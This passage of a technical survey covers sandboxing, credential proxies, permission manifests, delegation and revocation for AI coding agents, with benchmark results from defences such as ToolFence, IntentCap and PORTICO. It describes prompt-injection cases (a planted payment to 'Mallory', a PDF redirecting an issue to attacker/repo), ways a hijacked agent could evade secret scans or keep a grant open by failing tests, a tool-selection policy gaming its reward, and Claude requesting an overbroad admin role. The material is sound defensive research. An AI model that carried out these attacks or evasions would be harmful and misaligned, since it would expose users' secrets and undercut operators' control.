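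Most of these measurements come from each system's own developers, who used different machines, so small differences between rows mean little. Wang and Zheng timed Sandlock and Docker on the same computer, and Docker took about 44 times as long to run the trivial program. They also ran Redis, a database, under both. Redis ran as fast under Sandlock as it did unconfined, to within measurement noise, but at about 76% of that speed under Docker.

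Most of these delays are small next to a model call, which takes between half a second and three seconds by Zhao's and Maiti's estimates. Delays that recur many times within one command matter more. Maiti says gVisor's slower file reads hardly affect the company's agents, which spend most of their time waiting for the model. A coding agent running a large test suite could slow down noticeably, though, because it may read thousands of files.

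### Using a secret without holding it

The bug-fixing agent needs a token for the code-hosting service to open its pull request. To stop the agent from leaking this token, Aegis OS gives it a meaningless placeholder and keeps the real token in the proxy, which handles each request as follows:

1. The agent sends a web request with the placeholder where the token would normally go.
2. The proxy identifies the agent by the connection the request arrived on, so the agent cannot pose as another by changing the request's text.
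3. The proxy simplifies the web address, which defeats tricks such as a path that starts in a permitted directory and then climbs out of it. It compares the site, the method and the path with the rule for that token.
4. It scans the address and up to 64 KiB of the request's body for text that looks like a password or key.
5. If the request passes, the proxy substitutes the real token and forwards it. Otherwise the proxy returns an error.

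Checking only which site a request goes to would not be enough. On GitHub, one token might let the agent open a pull request in the company's repository and also publish the company's code as a gist, a snippet that anyone can read. Both requests go to the same site, but to different paths.

Maiti applies the method to other credentials, including the key for the model. Each agent sends its model requests to a neighbouring container, which adds the key and forwards them. Lu and colleagues' permission system can let an agent refer to a credential without being able to read it.

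A proxy stops the agent from copying a secret, but a hijacked agent can still make any request that the proxy's rules allow. Rules based on web addresses can be too broad. For example, when Git pushes code over HTTPS, the address names the repository but the branch name is in the request body, so a path rule cannot limit the agent to one branch. A gateway tool that pushes only to that branch can enforce the limit. The scan in step 4 catches careless leaks, but an agent could encode a secret so that the scan doesn't recognize it.

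The proxy also has to read each request to insert the token. For encrypted sites, the agent's programs must therefore either accept the proxy's certificate or send the proxy unencrypted requests. The proxy is then part of the trusted computing base and holds every secret, so it should be small and do little else.

### What two coding agents can reach by default

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex both come with operating-system sandboxes, but according to their mid-2026 documentation, neither starts the agent from an empty state.

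Claude Code users have to turn the sandbox on, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains. Shell commands in the sandbox can write to the working directory and its subdirectories, but Anthropic says that by default they can read the entire computer except for certain denied directories. On Linux, blocking local sockets requires an optional component.

Claude Code's sandbox covers shell commands and the programs they start, but not the built-in file tools, connected tool servers or hooks. According to a guide that the University of Vermont updated on 31 August 2026, permission rules inside the Claude Code process govern the built-in Read tool, whereas the kernel enforces the limits on shell commands. To put everything behind one boundary, Anthropic advises running the whole Claude Code process inside its sandbox runtime or a container.

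Codex starts with its network access off. When it runs on the user's machine, a sandbox typically limits it to the current workspace, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. OpenAI's *Permissions* lists three built-in profiles. One allows only reading, another also allows writes to the workspace and the system's temporary directories, and the third removes the local sandbox.

OpenAI suggests adding rules to make files such as local secrets unreadable, which implies that Codex can otherwise read them. A user who turns on network access also has to turn on a separate proxy feature to restrict which sites commands can reach. In its own work, OpenAI allows Codex to reach expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

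Both products restrict writing more tightly than reading. With either product's default settings, the bug-fixing agent could probably read credentials elsewhere on the laptop. Turning off network access stops a command from sending them out directly, but the agent could still copy them into the code it proposes.

### Choosing and combining layers

A sensible rule is to enforce each limit in the lowest layer that can express it, and to leave no way around that layer. For example, a kernel can restrict an agent to one directory, so the operator should not rely on a check inside the file tool for that. Limiting the agent to one pull request requires a gateway, because the kernel cannot enforce that limit.

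The outer boundary should enclose the whole runtime and all its tools, with the gateway and proxy outside as the only exits. The runtime then doesn't have to be trustworthy, because it has no more authority than the commands it runs. How strong the boundary should be depends on how much damage a fault in the kernel could cause. Sandlock may be enough on a machine that holds nothing valuable. A small virtual machine is better if the agent runs code from strangers beside a developer's private files, or if several customers share the computer.

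Two layers protect better than one only if a single fault cannot defeat both. Landlock inside an ordinary container adds useful restrictions, but both depend on the host's Linux kernel. A virtual machine and a proxy on a separate computer share fewer dependencies.

For the bug fix, the operator could start a small virtual machine that contains the compiler, the test runner and a copy of the repository. The machine would have one network connection to a proxy that adds the model's API key, and another to a gateway that can push one branch and open one pull request. If the tests needed packages, it would also have a connection to the package mirror. The developer's home directory would stay outside the machine.

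## Deciding and declaring what a task needs

Before a launcher can build the bug-fixing agent's virtual machine, somebody has to decide which files and connections it should include and what limits should apply. A manifest lists the capabilities and budgets that a task may receive. Granting too much leaves the agent with authority an attacker could use, while granting too little stops legitimate work or makes the agent ask for permission so often that people approve requests without reading them.

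### What a manifest contains

Each entry specifies a resource, the operations the agent may perform on it, the arguments those operations may take, how long the permission lasts and how much the agent may use. A manifest for the bug fix might look like this, with illustrative names and limits.

| Resource | Operations | Allowed arguments | Duration | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the repository shop/checkout | Read, write | Any path inside the copy | Until the task ends, at most two hours | 500 MB of new files |
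| Issue 412 | Read | That issue and its comments | Same | 20 requests |
| Test runner | Start, stop | The project's own test command | Same | 30 minutes of processor time, 4 GB of memory |
| Package mirror | Download | Packages that the project already lists | Until the first test run | 1 GB |
| Branch fix-412 | Push | That branch only | Until the task ends | 10 pushes |
| Pull requests in shop/checkout | Create | From fix-412 into the main branch | Until first use | 1 pull request |
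| Language model | Send messages | One named model | Until the task ends | 2 million tokens |

The agent gets only what the manifest lists, so it cannot merge its own pull request or read the developer's mail. The test runner needs its own limits because the agent can act through it.

The manifest in *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposed operating system for agents, has further fields. They identify the exact version of the agent's code, specify which data may flow to which outputs, and mark the actions that a person must confirm. A network permission has five parts: the domain, the start of the path, the method, the type of data and a budget.

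AgenticOS would build the agent's whole interface from the manifest at start-up. If the manifest declares no network access, the agent's memory contains no function for opening a connection or looking up a name. On Linux, the function exists and the kernel has to refuse the call. The design also replaces general-purpose calls, such as opening any file or running any program, with narrow ones such as "run unit test". A coding agent could partly get around this restriction, because it can write any program it likes as a unit test. Zhao and colleagues present AgenticOS as a concept, report no measurements, and accept that existing software would not run on it unmodified.

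### A declaration is only a request

Agents and software packages can usefully describe their own needs, but a trusted party must accept the description before a launcher acts on it. Otherwise, a launcher could give a code-formatting plug-in whatever its manifest listed, and the plug-in's author would be deciding what could run on the developer's machine and with what access.

*Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) applies this rule to packaged agents, using a runtime that sits between agents and an ordinary operating system. A package can list the capabilities it requires. The runtime records which of them the operator has not granted, so that the operator can review them, but the list neither grants a capability nor stops the agent from starting. The one exception is that, once the operator has accepted a package, the runtime may create a private copy of the package's files and grant the declared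 rights over that copy alone.

AgenticOS is less clear on this point, because the agent submits the manifest but the security analysis assumes that manifests come from a trusted source. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could declare "data analysis" while its code scans the network, and that no tool can always predict what a program will do. Their remedy for new tools is an admission process. An agent may help write a tool and draft its declaration, but the tool must be searched for undeclared effects, tested and signed before any agent can call it.

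### Agent libOS's admission rule

Accepting a manifest sets limits, but each action still needs a check when the agent attempts it. In Agent libOS, a process p may carry out a request r only if six conditions hold:

admit(p, r) = live(p) ∧ cap(C, r) ∧ ceiling(M, r) ∧ policyOrHuman(p, r) ∧ budget(p, r) ∧ primitive(r)

Here C is the set of capabilities the process holds, M is the task's manifest, and ∧ means "and". Suppose the request is to open the pull request.

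- **Live process.** The process that makes the request must still be running. A request left over from a task that the operator has stopped fails.
- **Capability.** The process must hold a capability that covers this operation on this resource. An explicit denial overrides any permission.
- **Task ceiling.** The request must fall within the manifest. The agent might hold a reusable capability for every repository in the company, but the bug fix's manifest would still limit it to one.
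- **Policy or human approval.** Either a fixed rule permits the request or a person approves it. After an approval, the runtime checks the process, the arguments and the state of the target again, so the agent cannot obtain approval for one pull request and open another.
- **Budget.** The process and all its ancestors must have enough left of whatever the request consumes. Having budget left does not authorise anything.
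- **Typed operation.** The request must go through a specific function that knows what kind of resource it is handling. For a file, that function works out the true location before checking it, much as the proxy in Aegis OS does with web addresses.

An action must meet every condition, so meeting one cannot make up for failing another. Suppose an injected instruction leads the agent to request the developer's mail, and the developer clicks "approve" without reading. The request still fails because the agent holds no capability for the mailbox. Approval works only for actions that the operator has already made possible, which limits the damage from a careless click.

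The ceiling has two weak points. First, it constrains the agent only if the operator writes an explicit manifest. Otherwise the runtime records what it granted at launch, and the operator's later grants can exceed that record. Second, in the current format an empty list of external effects forbids all of them, but leaving the list out adds no restriction and produces no error. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe defaults should expose this kind of omission. The capability check still applies when the list is missing.

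### Why permission to use a tool is too coarse

Many agent products grant access one tool at a time, so the agent either has the payment tool or does not. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) shows that this does not control whom the agent pays. In its example, a user asks an agent to pay $100 to BillPay, and a tool's output contains a planted instruction to pay Mallory. Both payments use the send_money tool and the same amount, so a rule that allows send_money allows both.

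ToolFence's capability for this task names the tool, labels its effect as financial, fixes the recipient and amount to the values in the user's request, and allows one use. Before each call, a program that contains no language model compares the proposed arguments with the fixed ones. The payment to Mallory fails because the recipient differs, and a second payment to BillPay fails because the agent has already used its one permission.

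An argument can also be tied to a source. If the user says to pay whoever is named in a particular bill, the recipient must be a value that the agent read from that bill during the session. This is weaker than fixing the value, since an attacker who can alter the bill can still choose the recipient. Arguments that carry no authority, such as the wording of a note, can be left unrestricted.

Li, Cao and Xiao measured how much each restriction adds. They collected actions that Qwen3-8B, a small language model, proposed on banking tasks from AgentDojo and on memory-poisoning cases from ASB, two benchmarks of attacks on agents. They added matched legitimate actions and two kinds of violation they constructed: using a permission at the wrong stage of a task, and reusing one that had run out. The set had 285 unauthorised proposals and 227 legitimate ones, and every version of the check allowed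 all the legitimate ones.

| What the permission fixes | Unauthorised proposals allowed, AgentDojo banking | Unauthorised proposals allowed, ASB |
|---|---|---|
| The tool only | 89.29% | 89.05% |
| Also the source of each sensitive argument | 84.52% | 79.60% |
| Also the stage of the task | 45.24% | 39.80% |
| Also the number of uses | 5.95% | 0% |

These percentages depend heavily on the mixture of violations. The limits on stage and on number of uses each stopped 113 proposals, most of which were probably constructed. The 89% is therefore not an estimate of how often a tool-level rule fails in practice. A separate experiment gives better evidence for checking arguments. On ASB, with Llama 3.3 70B, attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without the argument checks.

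All five unauthorised proposals that got past the strictest version came from one task, in which the user wrote in the request that the attacker's account belonged to a "new landlord". A check against the user's request cannot catch a false statement in the request itself.

*Beyond Static Sandboxing* (Sidik and Rokach, 2026) reports a second test of tool-level limits. Its system, AgentWarden, offers the agent only the tools that suit its type of task and blocks certain dangerous calls. On 949 AgentDojo attacks, it lowered the attack success rate from 90.3% to 88.9%. Sidik and Rokach explain that these attacks arrive in t
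 outputs, whereas AgentWarden governs tool calls. But such an attack generally has to end in a tool call to do harm, so a likely reason for the small change is that the attackers' goals needed only tools that AgentWarden left available.

Withholding a tool still helps when the task doesn't need it, or doesn't need it yet. In *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, Iyer and Babu (2026) hide an email agent's sending tool until a trusted step has confirmed the recipient. They say that this does not stop the agent from passing bad arguments to the tool once it is available. The protection also fails if text in an email can mark the recipient as confirmed.

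### Who can write the manifest

The developer of an ordinary application can list its permissions in advance. An Android app does a fixed set of jobs, and reviewers can inspect its code to see why it needs each permission. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has no fixed set of jobs and no code that shows why it needs each permission, because it works out its steps from a request that nobody knew when it was built. If a user asks an agent to comment on GitLab issue 745 that the work is done, the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs a new policy without write permission. Working out that policy from a fresh start is safe but discards what the agent has learned, while using the existing conversation lets untrusted text influence the policy.

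This is a good argument against finished manifests written in advance, but not against templates. A company that fixes many bugs can write one manifest with blanks for the repository, the issue and the branch. AgentWarden uses a rough version of this idea, with six hand-written task types, each with a minimum set of tools. A small model assigns the type from the user's first message. It can't confidently assign a type to about 12% of sessions, which get a read-only set of tools instead.

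A user can specify what a task needs by selecting things. When a developer selects issue 412 in shop/checkout and presses "fix", the selection identifies the repository and shows that the developer wants the agent to work on it. Nobody has to write a rule or interpret a written request. However, selections cover only what a user can point at, and few developers would think to select a package mirror, even when the task needs one.

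A language model can fill in the rest, provided that an attacker cannot influence the result. ToolFence uses a separate model that receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools that the operator has reviewed. It never receives web pages, files or tool output, so planted text cannot reach it. The enforcement layer also replaces some of what the model writes, such as a tool's type of effect, with values from the operator's records. The model can still misunderstand the request.

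*LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2026) describes IntentCap, a system designed on the assumption that an attacker may control the model that drafts permissions. The user sets the upper limit on the agent's permissions by selecting files, naming destinations and giving approvals. The model then proposes narrower, short-lived permissions, and a fixed program accepts or rejects each one.

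That program also checks where every part of a permission came from. Suppose a user selects two PDFs and asks the agent to extract their tables and create one issue in the repository org/proj, but one PDF contains hidden instructions to create the issue in attacker/repo instead. The issue's text may come from the PDFs, but the repository's name may come only from the user's request. Since attacker/repo doesn't appear in the request, the program rejects it. A tool's description may explain how to call the tool but may not determine the destination, and workflow instructions may suggest steps but may not expand what the user approved.

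The two systems have been tested in different ways. Li, Cao and Xiao ran complete agents, using four models, on four benchmarks that cover planted instructions, poisoned tool descriptions, poisoned memory and attacks that unfold over many steps. They compared ToolFence with other published defences, and it had the lowest attack success rate, or tied for it, in all 15 combinations of benchmark and model that they could complete. The following results are for the model Qwen3-max.

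| Benchmark | Attacks that succeed with no defence | Attacks that succeed with ToolFence | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with ToolFence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (planted instructions) | 21.2% | 0% | 66.3%, 64.3% |
| ASB (planted instructions and poisoned memory) | 40.2% | 4.2% | 71.5%, 67.2% |
| MCPTox (poisoned tool descriptions) | 38.1% | 6.1% | 67.2%, 65.4% |
| AgentLAB (long attacks) | 76.3% | 29.4% | 62.4%, 61.1% |

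On 200 AgentDojo cases, an average task took 10.3 seconds with ToolFence and 6.3 seconds without it. CaMeL, an earlier defence that also stopped every AgentDojo attack, took 81.7 seconds and completed far fewer ordinary tasks. However, the attacks came from existing benchmarks, and one designed specifically against ToolFence might work better.

Zheng and colleagues replayed recorded events through IntentCap's checking program instead of running live agents. The program accepted none of 3,746 security-sensitive events that it should have rejected, and it covered all 3,813 legitimate actions in another set. When the researchers treated all sources of text as equally trusted, it wrongly accepted 3,593 of 3,823 events, or 94%. This is good evidence that separating sources by trust prevents wrong acceptances. It does not yet show that a deployed agent would be safe, because they have not measured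 attack success or delay in a running system, or tried attacks designed to confuse the labelling of sources.

### Granting too much

OpenClaw, a widely used open-source personal assistant, offers the model every tool in every session. Sidik and Rokach estimate that this is fifteen times as many tools as it needs for summarising. They divided the number of tools the model called by the number on offer. The ratio was 0.067 for a summarising task, in which the model called one of 15 tools, and averaged 0.053 across 500 automatically generated tasks with no restrictions.

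The ratio measures use rather than need. Sidik and Rokach's list of minimum tools for summarising has three entries, so by that standard the excess is fivefold. A hundred of the 500 tasks were attacks, where the best outcome is often no tool call, which pulls the average down. The ratio also counts a web search and a command shell as one tool each, although a shell can do nearly everything the other tools can. Counting tools is therefore a poor way to measure an agent's authority, though a summarising agent plainly doesn't need a shell.

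Users also grant too much when they want to avoid permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), about half of its coding agent's active command-line users had written a rule letting certain shell commands run without approval. Many of those rules allow any command that starts with the name of a programming language such as Python, which is practically the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or open connections as easily as a shell can. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off.

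An agent that sets up access for others can also choose permissions that are too broad. When someone at Anthropic asked Claude to arrange read-only access to billing data, it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. An automatic check caught the mismatch.

### Granting too little

Li, Cao and Xiao's experiments show how much a rigid manifest can reduce task completion. With Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, agents under attack completed 44.3% of tasks when ToolFence could add permissions during the task. When the manifest was fixed at the start, they completed 35.8%, fewer than the 40.1% that agents completed with no defence. Fixing the manifest reduced attack success only from 5.1% to 4.8%.

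To add a permission, ToolFence first records the blocked action as a proposal, which has no effect by itself. A separate model reviews the proposal and its exact arguments. If the model approves, the enforcement layer issues a permission for this task, and the agent has to attempt the action again and pass the usual checks. Adding permissions this way creates a new vulnerability. In the long attacks, text spread over several records could make a harmful step look necessary for the task, and the reviewing model sometimes approved overly broad permissions.

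Automatically learned limits can also be too strict. AgentWarden's classifier blocked about 22 legitimate attempts to write files, mostly scripts for web servers, after training on 273 examples, 95% of which were calls it should block. Sidik and Rokach also trained a policy to choose the smallest set of tools for each task type. A policy rewarded for exposing few tools can easily score well without being useful. In production testing, both saved versions allowed only a memory-search tool whatever the task, and the system had to fall back on hand-written rules.

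A test of a manifest should count legitimate tasks that fail as well as attacks that succeed. Iyer and Babu report an over-block rate, the share of tasks requiring authorisation that fail because the agent never saw a tool it legitimately needed. For the coding agent, an operator could replay a few dozen old bug fixes under the proposed manifest and examine every refusal.

### Approval prompts that people stop reading

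An agent that lacks a permission usually asks the user for it. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of research proposals and commercial products, finds that the alternative to constant prompts is often a reviewing model that users have little or no control over. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

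Better evidence comes from a controlled experiment in which Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task in a test environment, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through, Anthropic replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

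Anthropic published the result to support making the classifier the default, and testers may care less about a borrowed environment than about their own files. Even so, the decline within sessions is what we would expect if people stop reading. The classifier can't replace a manifest either, since it let through about one dangerous command in nine. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

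Smaller studies support the same conclusion. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of the software practitioners surveyed believed they read permission requests carefully. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they did, and 13 said they chose "always allow" just to dismiss prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the command would do. A prompt to run "python3 setup.py", for instance, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains.

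Asking people to write general rules does not necessarily protect them better than asking them to review each action. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, another relied on a reviewing model, and a third set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. The group with standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than the group that reviewed each one (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

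The reason seems to be that people avoided deciding. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and a person approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Yan's participants who approved every action did comparatively well, but they saw only 18 prompts, far fewer than a developer may see in a day.

Prompts work better when they are rare and offer a real choice. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* lets users approve an action within stated limits, and users granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with it as with ordinary prompts. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual requests. The difference suggests that people exercise judgement when they see a whole task at once, although plans may also need correcting more often.

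For the bug fix, the developer could review the completed manifest once, before the agent starts. The runtime would then refuse anything outside it without prompting the developer. If the agent needed more, the developer would see a proposed new entry with its resource, arguments and budget, rather than a single command to approve. Colleagues would still review the agent's finished work in the pull request.

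## Delegating, narrowing and revoking capabilities

The bug-fixing agent's rights can still change after the developer approves the manifest and the agent starts running. The agent may start a sub-agent to write a missing test and pass it some access. It may need a particular file for only ten minutes. It may also start behaving strangely, and the operator may want to revoke its access before the task ends. The manifest sets the most access any agent may hold during the task, and each agent should usually hold less at any given moment.

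### Rights along a chain of agents

Suppose the launcher grants rights to the coding agent, which starts a test agent, which in turn starts a helper. The safe rule is that the helper may use a right only if every grant above it includes that right. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, writes this as an intersection:

K*(Π) = K₀ ∩ K₁ ∩ … ∩ Kₙ

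Here Π is the chain of principals, from the person who asked for the work to the agent about to act. Each Kᵢ is the set of capabilities recorded at step i that have not expired.

In the following example, either the test agent has made mistakes in the helper's grant, or an attacker has hijacked the test agent and is granting the helper as much as possible.

| Right | Launcher's grant to the coding agent | Coding agent's grant to the test agent | Test agent's grant to the helper | What the helper may do |
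|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read files | Whole repository | Whole repository | payments/ and tests/ | payments/ and tests/ |
| Write files | Whole repository | tests/ | payments/ and tests/ | tests/ |
| Start the test runner | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Push to branch fix-412 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Expires at | 15:00 | 14:00 | 14:30 | 14:00 |

The helper cannot push because the coding agent created the test agent without permission to push. A system that checked only the latest grant, or only the launcher's, would allow the push. Tallam says existing authorisation systems typically make this mistake by reducing the chain to one member, usually the most recent caller.

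Tallam's design also rejects an oversized grant as malformed when an agent tries to make it. If every grant passes that check, the last set in the chain already equals the intersection. But each Kᵢ records what a principal held when it delegated, so the intersection can still include rights that the principal lost later. If the operator took the test runner away from the coding agent at 13:30, the test agent could keep using it until 14:00. The enforcement layer must also check whether anyone has revoked a grant higher up the chain.

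Tallam claims that this rule prevents confused deputies, which is true when a deputy needs only its caller's rights. But Hardy's compiler also had to write a statistics file that its users could not write. The intersection of the user's and the compiler's rights excludes that file, so the compiler would still need a separate grant for it.

The intersection also limits only what the helper may do directly, so the helper can still write a message that persuades the coding agent to push something harmful. *AgentCap*, a permission system by Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), lets agents exchange messages without sharing rights, on the principle that communication does not imply authority. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, that principle holds for permission, but communication can extend authority.

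### Enforcing the rule between machines

On one machine, the enforcement layer can keep a table of which agent holds which capabilities. Sub-agents on other machines need to carry proof of their rights, in a form they can't alter to gain more. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a token designed for this purpose. It resembles a web cookie, except that any holder can add restrictions, called caveats.

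A macaroon relies on HMAC, a function that computes a short tag from a key and a message. Without the key, nobody can compute the tag. The method works as follows:

1. The code-hosting service chooses a secret key k and an identifier n, and computes the tag s₀ = HMAC(k, n). It gives the coding agent a token containing n and s₀.
2. The coding agent wants to restrict the token to one branch. It adds the caveat c₁, "only fix-412", computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁), and replaces s₀ with s₁.
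3. The test agent adds a caveat c₂, "only before 14:00", and replaces s₁ with s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂).
4. When the helper presents the token, the service starts from k and recomputes every tag in order. It accepts the request only if the final tag matches and the request satisfies every caveat.

The helper can add a third caveat, but to remove the second it would need s₁, which is no longer in the token and can't be computed from s₂. No agent had to contact the service to restrict the token. *Cryptographic Security of Macaroon Authorization Credentials* (López-Alt, 2013) gives formal definitions of security for these tokens.

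A request must satisfy every caveat in a macaroon, so the token permits only what all the caveats allow. For example, if a token contains several expiry times, the earliest applies, as Madden (2024) notes in slides on using macaroons with OAuth. Madden also lists reasons not to use macaroons, chiefly that they have no standard and that the best-known library is unpopular.

A macaroon also works for anyone who copies it. If the helper finds the coding agent's original token in a log file, it can use that token without the caveats added later. One remedy is to tie each token to a second key that the runtime holds and the model never sees. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, a design published by the network company Cloudflare, suggests using an existing standard, DPoP, for this. A DPoP proof covers a request's method and web address but not its body or tool arguments, so the runtime must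 send exactly the request it checked.

*AgentKernel*, a proposed operating system for agents by Zou, Guo and colleagues (2026), has a trusted kernel issue every sub-agent's credentials. Each agent has a signed card that states the most it may ever do. When an agent starts a sub-agent, the kernel compares the requested rights with the parent's signed card, enforces a maximum chain length, and ends the new card's validity no later than the parent's. For a chain of agents A₀ to Aₙ, the resulting property is:

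S(Aₙ) ⊆ S(Aₙ₋₁) ⊆ … ⊆ S(A₀)

An operator's policy can deny rights listed on an agent's card but cannot grant any others, so a careless policy does less damage. Zou and colleagues argue from the design that this restriction holds, and leave machine-checked proofs for later.

AgentCap has a tighter rule, under which a delegated token must keep its parent's action and resource, its number of uses and lifetime cannot increase, and its remaining chain length must fall. The coding agent therefore could not narrow its right to write to the whole repository down to tests/ alone. Someone would have to define that narrower right in the policy beforehand. Before each use, AgentCap follows the chain from the presented token back to the original, checking every signature and whether any step has been revoked. This took a median of 151 microseconds for a three-step chain. In controlled tests, AgentCap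 rejected all nine attempts to expand delegated rights or reuse them in an unrelated session.

A child's grant should fit within both what its parent originally received and what the parent has left. PunkGo, which Jing Zhang (2026) describes in *Right to History*, applies this rule to the targets, actions and budget of every sub-grant.

### Ways to take a right back

Redell's forwarder, which relays requests until its owner switches it off, is the oldest of these methods and works well when everything runs on one machine. Forwarders can also be chained. If the launcher gives the coding agent a forwarder for the repository, the coding agent can put a second forwarder in front of it and give the second one to the test agent. Switching off the second forwarder cuts off the test agent and its helper, while switching off the first also cuts off the coding agent. AgentKernel's cards are meant to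 achieve the same result, as revoking an agent's card also cancels the cards of all its descendants.

Expiry times need no message to the holder, so they still work when a machine is unreachable. But a stolen right remains usable until it expires, and a short lifetime can interrupt legitimate work such as a long test run. Tallam requires every grant to expire and has a controller renew grants at intervals, with a record of each renewal. Renewal should not undo an earlier decision. In Silverlock's design, renewal rechecks the task's original limits and any later restrictions, so it cannot restore a right that the system has removed.

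A signed token is harder to cancel early, because its signature remains valid. According to MDWiki's *Macaroons (computer science)*, a service can change the secret key, which cancels every macaroon made from it, or keep a list of individual tokens to refuse. Every machine that accepts the tokens must then check that list.

Another method ties each handle to a numbered period, often called an epoch. The server records the current period for each grant, and each handle refers to the period in which the server issued it. To revoke the grant, the server ends the period. All copies of the handle then fail, and the server doesn't have to find them.

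### PORTICO

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) applies numbered periods to coding agents. Its system, PORTICO, sits between the model and its tools and addresses rights that remain available after the reason for granting them has ended. For each task, an operator writes a contract that lists the rights the agent starts with, the extra rights it may request, the events that end them, and what the agent may never do.

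In the main example, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from src/api.py into src/serialization.py:

1. PORTICO starts the agent with access to src/api.py, that file's tests, and the command that runs them.
2. The agent tries to read notes/packaging.md. PORTICO refuses, because no rule in the contract can grant access to it.
3. The agent requests access to src/serialization.py. The contract allows this, so PORTICO issues handles for reading and writing the file. They appear among the agent's options on its next turn, and the request itself opens nothing.
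4. The agent uses one handle to read the file and another to edit it.
5. The tests pass. PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the agent's options.
6. The agent tries an old handle. PORTICO refuses before the file tool runs, because the grant's period has ended.
7. The agent tries the packaging notes again, and PORTICO refuses as before.

Every temporary right goes through the same cycle of request, grant, use and closure. The agent can start the cycle, but closure depends on events that PORTICO or the surrounding workflow observes, such as a test run that PORTICO launched, the end of a phase, or a person's decision. If the model writes that it has finished a subtask, PORTICO logs the claim but does not act on it. A new grant for the same file requires a new trusted event.

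The guarantee depends on several assumptions. Every tool call must pass through PORTICO, and its catalogue must correctly map each call to its resources and effects, which is difficult for shell commands. PORTICO must process closures before the agent's next call. The experiments handled one request at a time, and a system that handles several at once must recheck each handle immediately before the effect to avoid a race. Any mistake in the contract also carries over to PORTICO.

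A hijacked agent may also have some influence over when a grant closes. PORTICO runs the tests, but the agent can edit both the code and the test file, so it could keep a grant open by making the tests fail. The grant would then last until another closing event, such as the end of the phase. An expiry time would limit the delay.

To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro built a second version that issues the same grants at the same moments but never closes them.

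| What the agent or script attempted after closure | Attempts | Succeeded with PORTICO | Succeeded without revocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file again | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Write through an old handle, in a fixed script | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Change a file, change Git data or contact a network address through an old handle, with a live model | 6 | 0 | 6 |

In the rereading test, PORTICO rejected all ten later uses, while the other version permitted all ten. Both completed the task in all ten runs. In the fixed scripts, PORTICO carried out none of the six forbidden writes, while the other version carried out all six.

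These tests are very small, and Santos-Grueiro does not count repeated runs as independent samples. The outcome was also nearly certain in advance, since a system that never revokes a right will accept it later. The results are good evidence that PORTICO's revocation worked in these cases. They don't measure how often a real agent would misuse an unrevoked right, because the scripts and instructions called for the misuse.

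Another comparison tested whether hiding unavailable options from the model helps. It pitted PORTICO against a version that kept the same checks but showed the model a broad set of options. Neither version carried out a forbidden action. Over 20 runs, the checks blocked 84 proposals with the broad set and 67 under PORTICO. On a different group of tasks, they blocked 39 with the broad set and 48 under PORTICO. The check at the moment of use therefore seems to provide the protection, and the benefit of hiding options is unclear.

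Revocation also reduces the number of tasks agents complete. On 37 coding tasks, each run five times, agents under PORTICO finished 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 under a fixed list of permissions. Agents that had only their starting rights and could not request more finished about 21% of runs. Santos-Grueiro also tested 42 combinations of contract and model on real open-source projects. PORTICO completed 31, while a version that kept grants open for the whole task completed all 42. The other 11 failed under PORTICO because the contract closed access too early, provided no way to regain it, or relied on a model that did not request it again.

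In a separate run of 14 real-project contracts, every version, including the one with full access, completed every task without a violation. The evidence from real projects therefore shows a drawback more clearly than a benefit. It makes sense to revoke rights that could do serious harm, such as network access, and to keep ordinary source files accessible until the task ends.

### Withdrawing rights after suspicious requests

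PORTICO closes a right when its purpose has ended. AgentCap can also withdraw rights because of how an agent behaves. It gives each agent a trust score between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8 by default. After a suspicious outcome, including any refused request, AgentCap multiplies the score by 0.7. After a normal outcome, it raises the score by 1% of the gap between the score and 1.

Three suspicious outcomes in a row lower the score to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. With the default thresholds, the agent loses its write access after the second. After the third, AgentCap revokes all the agent's rights and sandboxes it, so it can't obtain new rights.

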